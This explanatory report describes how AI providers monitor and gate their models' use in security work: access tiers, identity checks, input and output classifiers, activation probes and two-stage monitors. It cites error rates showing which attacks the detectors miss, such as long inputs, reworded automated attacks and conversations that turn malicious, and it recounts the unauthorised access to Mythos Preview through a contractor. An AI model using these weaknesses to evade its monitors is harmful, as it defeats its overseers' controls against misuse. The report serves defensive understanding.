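# How AI providers monitor and control the use of their models in security work after release

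## How a hosted model stays under its provider's control

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models and sell access to them. These models are good at computer security work, including reading source code, finding flaws in it and writing programs, called exploits, that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) reported that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years. Such a tool appeals both to software maintainers who want to repair flaws and to criminals who want to exploit them first. The companies try to serve the maintainers and keep out the criminals, and much of that work happens after release, while customers are using the model.

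Most of these models are released as hosted models, which means that customers get permission to send text to the model and receive text back. The company that develops and serves the model, the provider, keeps its parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) on servers that the provider or a cloud partner controls. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can change the terms of access at any time after release, for example by adding a check, closing an account or shutting down the service.

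Anthropic turned off a hosted model, Mythos 5, in 2026. The announcements on its product page for a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, include an apology to customers for the loss of access. A later announcement restores access for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model. The page also describes a less visible form of control. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic runs different safeguards around it. The public gets Fable, which has automated blocks on tasks such as writing exploits, while vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

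The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes its parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run them privately and alter them. The developer receives none of these users' requests. Users can leave out any separate monitoring program, and further training can weaken the refusals that the developer built into the model. The developer can later take the file down, but existing copies will keep working.

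OpenAI hosts some of its models and publishes the parameters of others, known as open-weight models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers both kinds through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps suspicious traffic from OpenAI's hosted models for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. AWS gives no reason, but the rule would achieve little for these models, since a customer who disliked it could run the same model elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits handicap them against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

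Even with a hosted model, a provider cannot take back an exploit it has already delivered, which is a reason to run checks before the model answers as well as after. The provider would also lose control if someone stole the model's parameters, because the thief would effectively have an open-weight model.

### One request, from the keyboard to the stored record

Suppose a hospital group has hired a security analyst to test its defences. A vendor has announced a flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer software, and she wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it on their server or whether some setting already protects it. She asks a coding assistant that runs on her laptop and uses a hosted model.

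The assistant is the customer's software and the first place where anyone can see or stop the request. It may send her sentence with the earlier conversation, the server's configuration files and a list of tools the model can call. Her employer can log or forbid all of this. If the model answers with a command to run, the assistant runs it on her side and sends the result back as a new request, so an afternoon's work may involve a hundred such requests. The provider sees only what the assistant sends, not the rest of the hospital's network or the contract that authorises her to test it.

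Many companies buy models through a cloud platform such as Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud, and the platform also checks which account is calling and whether that account may use the model. For example, AWS limited Claude Mythos Preview to a list of approved organisations (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Some models also require the customer to accept storage of prompts and answers. If the customer's settings do not allow this, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error (AWS, *Data retention*).

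On this route, the cloud company may monitor use instead of the developer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. Microsoft makes a similar promise for OpenAI's models on Foundry. Its filters screen prompts and answers as they pass through, and its employees may read material that the automated system has flagged. These arrangements change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that anyone using that model on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. According to more recent AWS documentation, Amazon keeps the material itself and shares none of it with outside developers.

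The provider also runs a classifier, a separate automated system that scores the analyst's request, the model's answer or both for signs of forbidden use. If the score is too high, the service can refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, a step called fallback. Fable 5.2 passes blocked security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, described the same method with GPT-5.2 as the substitute.

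Providers can also control use through the model itself. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal credentials. While a model is working, the provider can run an activation probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal numerical states instead of its text.

The last stage is the review of stored traffic, which happens too late to stop an answer but allows slower analysis. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider does not keep prompts and answers apart from stated exceptions. In offline monitoring, automated systems can search this stored traffic for patterns that no single request reveals. The findings can affect the analyst's next request, because under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* the company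 may warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access.

### The same words from a tester and a criminal

Now suppose a criminal plans a ransomware attack on the same hospitals. He names the flaw, describes the server and asks whether the flaw is exploitable. His wording may match the analyst's almost exactly, including the claim that he has permission. The requests are similar because organisations hire penetration testers like the analyst to do what an attacker would do and report how far they got. This is a dual-use request, which can serve defence or attack depending on who asks and whether they have authority.

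The difficulty of the case depends on how far the request goes. In a post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories, and the analyst's job involves three of them. Repairing the flaw is benign use, which the classifiers are meant to allow. Checking whether the server has the flaw, where other tools could do as much, is low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction. Writing a working exploit and trying it on the server is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic set out to block for everyone on Fable 5. That is awkward for the analyst because the exploit would settle her question, since a flaw that looks exploitable on paper sometimes turns out not to be. The fourth category, prohibited use, covers ransomware, other malware and similar work that helps attackers far more than defenders.

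Anthropic's test for the high-risk category is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A provider cannot determine this from the text of a request. A classifier given only the text has no basis for scoring two identical requests differently, so any cut-off will either pass both or stop both, however good the classifier is. The provider needs a verified identity, the account's history, or evidence about who owns the server to tell the tester from the criminal. Anthropic said that it would keep blocking high-risk work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's scheme for security professionals, who can apply for fewer blocks if the classifiers interrupt their work. Its examples of interrupted work include exploit validation, the analyst's task.

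Most requests are not worded identically, and for these the quality of the classifier does matter. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a classifier's output as a type of harm and a level of confidence. The provider decides how much confidence is enough to act on. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake. If the provider acts at a lower level of confidence, both rates tend to rise.

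Even when a classifier has a low false-positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong if harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 security requests come from criminals. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 90 of those requests and also flag 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct, which is a good reason not to treat a flag as proof. Anthropic states in its policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

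Anthropic's classifier blocks some benign and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for previous models. Anthropic later said that it recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the safeguards are as robust as before, Help Net Security reported. The drop in blocks alone does not show how many fewer requests were blocked by mistake.

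### OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's narrower release

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, describes these measures together. The fourth of its five pillars, "Preserving visibility and control in deployment", covers what happens once people are using the models.

OpenAI's default safeguards for general users are the model's trained refusals and classifiers that look for abuse. OpenAI also offers tiered access, which gives more trusted customers more capable and more permissive models, depending on their identity, their purpose, their own security and how much their work protects others. Customers with more access have more obligations, which include identity checks, legal attestations, security commitments, a duty to report abuse, and monitoring. The tiered access programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called OpenAI Daybreak and has tiers named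 Blue and Red.

The third element is offline monitoring, which OpenAI supplements with threat intelligence (information about known attackers and their tools and infrastructure). OpenAI compares possible misuse with trusted intelligence sources to spot threat actors and compromised accounts. If a ransomware gang stole the analyst's password, for example, its requests might look just like hers but come from an internet address that investigators already link to the gang. Such findings can lead OpenAI to act against an account, warn a partner company or change the model.

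Last come controls that OpenAI can tighten after launch. If the risk rises, it can:

- block more kinds of request;
- add friction for particular accounts, or make users prove their identity again;
- cut the amount of use an account is allowed;
- move a customer to a lower tier, or remove access altogether.

Tiered access loosens the default safeguards for the people who can do the most with the model, so if vetting fails or an account is stolen, monitoring and the later controls have to limit the damage. The plan is a statement of intent from a company that sells this access, and it doesn't include detection rates or how often vetting fails. It offers only a "risk-based framework" for confidentiality, which preserves privacy "where appropriate".

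Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It said that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it intended to test them on a less risky model. Anthropic controlled the use of Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who had access. According to *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, classifiers monitored the partners' use but did not block it.

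In its plan, OpenAI rejects confining such models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. It argues that attackers will not wait and that criminals already get real help from middling models. It also expects the strongest capabilities to spread whatever the leading companies do, so it prefers to equip many defenders first. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company did not think it should be the sole judge of who gets its tools, as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. But OpenAI was still the one verifying and approving applicants. The argument for speed is strongest if attackers have comparable tools. If they do not, a short list of partners allows time to repair flaws, but it disadvantages every hospital or water company that is not on it.

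In practice, the two companies' approaches have become more similar. In June, Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to the public with safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that the Glasswing members would move into Specialized Access, one of three tiers in a verification programme that security teams can apply to. Anthropic and the US government review new applicants for that tier together.

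## Verifying customers and setting access tiers

Verifying customers' identities can let a provider tell a hospital's security analyst from a ransomware criminal even when both send the same prompt. If the provider has confirmed that an account belongs to the hospital's security team, it can restrict that account less, for example by blocking only the requests it scores as riskiest.

In the earlier invented example, the classifier flagged about 11 legitimate requests for every criminal one it caught. Suppose vetting cuts the criminals' share from 100 in every 100,000 requests to 1. The same classifier would still flag about 1,000 legitimate requests, with a 90% chance of catching the one criminal request. If the vetting works, the provider has good reason to loosen its blocks for this group, though looser blocks would also help any criminal who gets in.

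### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak and CVP

In June 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels, according to an OpenAI help page from the time. Everyone started with GPT-5.5 under standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis. For authorised offensive work, including penetration testing and exploit development, OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and required stronger verification.

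Verified defenders now use Daybreak Blue and offensive testers use Daybreak Red, but what they get depends on the model. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. Users need Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue users get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. A team with Blue alone must therefore choose between a newer model with ordinary refusals and an older one with fewer. Organisations with Red approval can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but they need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

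Before October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) had one access level, covering only Opus and Sonnet models, and Glasswing members got Mythos separately. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced this arrangement. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.2, and differ in how far the safeguards are loosened. A hospital's defenders can therefore use Anthropic's strongest security model in the lowest tier, whereas OpenAI keeps its specialised models for Red.

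### What an applicant has to show

Suppose the hospital group applies to Anthropic. According to Anthropic, an administrator has to apply from the account the team will use, because approval does not carry over to the group's other accounts. Anthropic asks for the group's legal name, address and registration number, and it verifies the person applying. An independent researcher has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

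OpenAI's process for businesses is similar. The applicant fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the named contact to verify the business. OpenAI then checks for itself whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

These identity checks can establish that the hospital group exists, but not that anyone there does security work. For Defense Access, the lowest CVP tier, Anthropic asks the team to describe its work. For Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks, it asks for evidence. An in-house team has to supply:

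- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate (an audited information-security standard) or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least 12 months;
- the team's name, lead and approximate size;
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance;
- the testers' professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

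A specialist testing firm needs only one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The hospital also has to formally state that it has the security controls. Anthropic can enforce some of these through Claude Console, its site for developers, where access stays inactive until the settings meet the tier's requirements. For other controls, such as background checks on staff, the application instructions require the statement but don't list any proof to submit.

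Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while the review continues, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. At OpenAI, a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers checking whether the file-transfer flaw is real, but the analyst needs Red Team Access to write an exploit and attack the hospital's server with it. The table compares the tiers, using the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

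| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | CVP Defense Access | CVP Red Team Access | CVP Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can apply** | Organisations; individuals aged 18 or over | Businesses and enterprises | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Organisations with authority to test critical systems |
| **Permitted work** | Assessing flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Offensive tests of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
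| **User limit** | No number given; administrators enable approved users | No number given; administrators enable approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| **Required controls** | Individuals: physical security key. Organisations: business verification | Business verification and single sign-on; for GPT-6 Cyber, also a list of allowed internet addresses by default | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days. From 15 December 2026: phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
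| **Still prohibited** | Malicious or unauthorised work; access for customers or other outsiders | Same as Blue | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Same as Defense | Same as Defense |

Customers who buy Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform apply for the same CVP tiers. They also have to link their Google project to Anthropic's portal, accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

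Anthropic tested its access tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of whether a model can plan and carry out multistage cyber operations. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%).

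The model's success rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The safeguards in Red Team Access therefore did not measurably limit the model on this kind of task, and Anthropic was relying on its choice of customers to prevent misuse. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier in real time, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security. The test was also small, with ten challenges, and it did not measure how often Defense customers run into blocks during ordinary defensive work.

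### Why approval alone unlocks nothing

After OpenAI approves an organisation, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for chosen users or for a particular API project, which is a separate area with its own keys for connecting software to the model. Someone using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT login then also has to turn on Daybreak before making a request.

To test the set-up, OpenAI suggests that the customer ask the model for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and run it only on a local machine. If the set-up is wrong, the model may refuse and offer to write a defensive check instead.

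Anthropic also leaves activation to the customer's administrator on most of its products. The administrator assigns CVP to a workspace in Claude Console and to a role on enterprise plans. Neither company lets customers enable access on the default API project or workspace. One reason to keep this access separate is that if the hospital ran a public appointment chatbot in the same workspace as its testers, anyone using the chatbot could benefit from the testers' looser safeguards. Both companies restrict this access to internal work unless they separately approve its use for clients.

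Anthropic suspends an organisation's CVP access if it exceeds its user limit. For example, if an organisation with Red Team Access adds a 76th person in the Console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the total.

The rules on credentials guard against the theft of API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, so anyone who copies it can pose as the customer. Developers sometimes leave keys in code that other people can read. If a key expires after seven days, a criminal who finds it a month later can't use it.

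Defense Access in the Console stops allowing API keys on 15 December 2026. The two higher tiers already prohibit them. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's software proves its identity and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to steal.

For human users, the main danger is a fake login page that collects passwords. OpenAI gave existing individual Daybreak users until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key. SecurityBrief explains that, unlike a password, the credential on such a key can't be copied or remotely extracted. OpenAI also requires an account setting that lets users switch off weaker fallback logins, which attackers often target, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

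### Stolen accounts, insiders and work beyond the agreed scope

A physical security key would stop a criminal who tricked the analyst into typing her password on a fake page. It would help much less if malware took over her laptop after she signed in, because the malware's requests would come from an authenticated session. Requiring company-controlled devices and malware protection reduces that risk. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a thief could not use a stolen API key from their own network.

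An insider passes identity checks by using their real identity. Anthropic tries to keep the number of possible insiders small by allowing only the team named in the application to use Red Team or Specialized Access, and by requiring their employer to attest to background checks. These measures would not reveal that a trusted tester had begun selling exploits.

Verification also addresses only part of Anthropic's question about who is doing high-risk work and under what authorisation. An identity check addresses who is doing the work. For authorisation, a hospital applying for Red Team Access confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not inspect each approval as part of the application process.

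A verified tester could still attack a server outside the agreed scope, either deliberately or by mistyping an address. OpenAI's policy counts work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, but the company still has to detect it. This is one reason to monitor verified customers, and CVP by default requires them to let Anthropic retain data for that purpose.

### Defenders who cannot get through the checks

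The same checks can exclude honest people. A freelance penetration tester cannot apply as an individual for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. A small firm without an accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A one-person consultancy cannot meet the two-tester rule, but a recent CVE credit in the firm's name would qualify it by another route.

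Region and account type can also exclude people. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals must turn on a security setting that is unavailable on employer-managed accounts. One user described this account problem in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The user wrote that OpenAI's support team had suggested a personal account, which passed Persona's identity check but still got a message that it might be ineligible.

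OpenAI acknowledges that it has also removed access from some individual Blue accounts by mistake, because of a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and asked those users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back. One post in another forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, describes access that worked until 19 August 2026 and then disappeared. The forum posts are unverified and cannot show how common such problems are. But OpenAI's rules make a wrong decision hard to contest, because its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

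Being refused access may now also hurt a security firm commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the AI companies have become a new centre of power in the industry because they help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, people without Anthropic's approval reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had not so far detected a breach beyond the vendor's systems or any compromise of its own.

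The fuller account comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by other outlets, and Anthropic has not confirmed it in detail. The group communicated through a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

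Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report. If so, Anthropic had either failed to detect the group or failed to block its access.

The reported route went through a contractor whose access came from work for Anthropic, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's members or other customers would not have blocked it. A provider also has to apply the limits it sets on customers' people, devices and credentials to its own staff and suppliers.

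### The US government's part in deciding who gets access

Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, the US government became involved in deciding who could use Anthropic's most permissive tier. In April, the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House was concerned about computing capacity and security, according to the article, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms nevertheless had access by early June.

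On 12 June the government went further and issued an export-control order telling Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for foreign nationals inside or outside the US, including Anthropic employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also have to apply for individual licences, and that it cut off all customers, not only foreign nationals, to be sure of complying. Business verification would not have solved this problem, because proof that a hospital exists does not establish the nationality of each person who logs in.

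About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter described in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. On 30 June, in a notice reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models. But the government stayed involved in decisions about access. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was expanding Glasswing alongside US government partners, with a focus on organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

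The government now regularly takes part in these decisions through the joint review of Specialized Access. According to Anthropic, applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank payment networks, and must list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members did not need new approval for the models they already used.

A government may be better able than a software company to confirm who runs a power grid, or to know that a foreign intelligence service is behind an applicant. In its instructions, Anthropic does not name the agency, give its criteria or state whether it can veto an applicant. A grid operator outside the US would have to accept the US government's role in the review, months after that government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Anthropic expects this to affect few operators, because it considers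 Defense Access sufficient for most critical infrastructure.

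## Detecting harmful requests as they arrive

The provider checks requests from customers in every tier while the model is working on them. The checks have to be fast because the customer is waiting for an answer, and cheap because the provider pays to run them on all its traffic.

### What each check reads and what it costs

One check is the model itself, which its developer trains to decline harmful requests. When the hospital's analyst asks for an exploit, the model answers or refuses based on the conversation. This needs no separate program and adds no delay. But people find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, that current training methods are not robust enough to prevent this. A trained refusal is also hard to relax for one customer, whereas a provider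 can set a separate classifier differently for a verified red team.

Anthropic's design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written description of what the system should allow and forbid. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. SC Media reported that Anthropic used "violative cyber exchanges" and attacks from its own automated testing systems for Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

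If a classifier has to approve the prompt before the model starts, the customer waits longer for the first word. A classifier that reads the answer can work alongside the model, but it may cut a reply off partway. Either way, the provider pays to run a second language model. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), puts the extra computation required by the 2025 system at 23%.

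The two classifiers could also miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. The follow-up paper therefore tested an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and uses it as context while scoring the answer a few words at a time. People hired to break the safeguards found about 0.009 serious failures per 1,000 attempts with the exchange classifier, compared with 0.019 with the older pair. The comparison is rough because the lower rate is based on only two failures. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the pair.

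An activation probe takes much less computing than a separate classifier. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it updates as it works. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already calculated the numbers, so the probe adds very little computing or delay. Cunningham and colleagues give an example for a mid-sized Google model in which a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

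A single unusual token can push up a probe's score, so Anthropic trained its probe on an average over 16 tokens. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A probe depends on one model's internal numbers, so a provider would normally have to train a new probe for each new model.

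### Putting a cheap detector in front of a stronger one

Running a strong classifier on every request wastes compute when nearly all requests are harmless. In a two-stage design, a detector that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. Suppose an analyst asks the model to tidy up a report and then to write an exploit. The detector would probably let the first request through and pass on the second. The stronger classifier would then score that exchange, and the provider would use the score to help decide whether to block it.

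The average cost per request is:

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *f* is the fraction of requests that the first stage passes on.

Suppose the strong classifier costs $3 per 1,000 requests, a price invented for illustration. Using it on a million requests would cost $3,000. Anthropic's first two-stage version started with a smaller classifier, at about a third of the price, which passed about 10% of traffic to the strong one. That would cost $1,000 for the first stage and $300 for the second. Anthropic then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total would fall to about $165.

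That is an eightfold reduction, matching the one Cunningham and colleagues report for the change. They also report that the final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Part of that larger reduction came from a more efficient second-stage classifier rather than from the two-stage design.

Average delay follows the same formula if only the requests that reach the second stage have to wait for it.

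The second stage checks only the requests that the first stage flags, so it can't catch harmful requests that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful requests and the second recognises 90% of those, together they catch about 88%. The second stage also reduces the number of legitimate requests that are blocked. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those flags, the system blocks only 0.05% of legitimate requests. It therefore makes sense for the first stage to flag many more requests than are actually harmful.

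In December 2025, Anthropic ran a "shadow" test of its system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring requests without acting on the scores. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it, so the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage used a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. This worked better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

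The 0.05% figure includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so it is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The system would have wrongly refused at most 500 requests in a million. Cunningham and colleagues compare the figure with 0.38% for the 2025 system. But their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the new design accounts for much less of the improvement than that comparison suggests.

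The system was also hard to break. Testers found one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. No one found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that worked on all eight of the test's harmful questions.

All these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they may not carry over to cyber. The cost formula applies to any subject, but *f* and the refusal rate depend on how often harmless requests resemble harmful ones, which happens constantly in security work. If a cyber probe had to pass 30% of requests on, the bill in the example would rise from $165 to $900.

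Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast filter that OpenAI has used for biology, which checks only whether the topic is biology and sends anything that matches to a stronger check. A similar filter for cybersecurity would send nearly all of a security company's requests to the stronger check, so it would save almost no computation for that customer.

### Results on cyber requests

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on cyber requests. They trained the probes on the internal numbers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with the same model given written instructions to act as a classifier. Both used only the customer's input, not the model's answer. The table shows their error rates, with a simple linear probe for comparison. The "selected probe" is the design the researchers chose for further experiments.

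| Test requests | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate requests wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary coding, very long input | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Long security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| **Attack requests missed** | | | |
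| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Very long input | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Known public jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacks reworded by an automated tester | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |

The selected probe wrongly flagged security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Security experts had picked those questions because they look like attacks, so such questions would probably make up a smaller share of a hospital's real traffic. The result still supports the paper's argument that cybersecurity is especially difficult to monitor.

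The simple probe missed nearly every attack in very long inputs because it averages its score over the whole text. The long coding inputs in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a few harmful sentences barely change an average over that much code. The selected probe instead scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which let the researchers train it on short texts only. Training a probe on long texts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

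The probe did better on long inputs and known jailbreaks, while Gemini did better on conversations that turn malicious and on automated attacks, so neither method was clearly better. Gemini was working from a general instruction, so a classifier trained specifically for cybersecurity might beat both.

Google's two-stage design differs from Anthropic's because the probe can make the final decision to allow or flag a request. It allows requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini. One version made slightly fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. According to the paper, the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

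Google has used these findings to put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. However, the paper reports that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

More recent evidence on cyber traffic comes from Anthropic and mostly concerns blocks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites a benchmark table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the cyber safeguards lowered the score on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic may have since reduced this problem, as Help Net Security reported a drop in cyber blocks for Fable 5.2.

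### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the score at which a provider acts. Lowering it raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A better detector can catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, but the provider still has to decide how many wrongful blocks to accept for each additional attack it catches.

Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error an explicit weight. Each percentage point of missed attacks counts as 5, of wrongly flagged security questions as 2, and of wrongly flagged ordinary requests as 50. They weighted errors on ordinary requests so heavily because attacks are very rare, and a small error rate on everyone else would affect a great many people.

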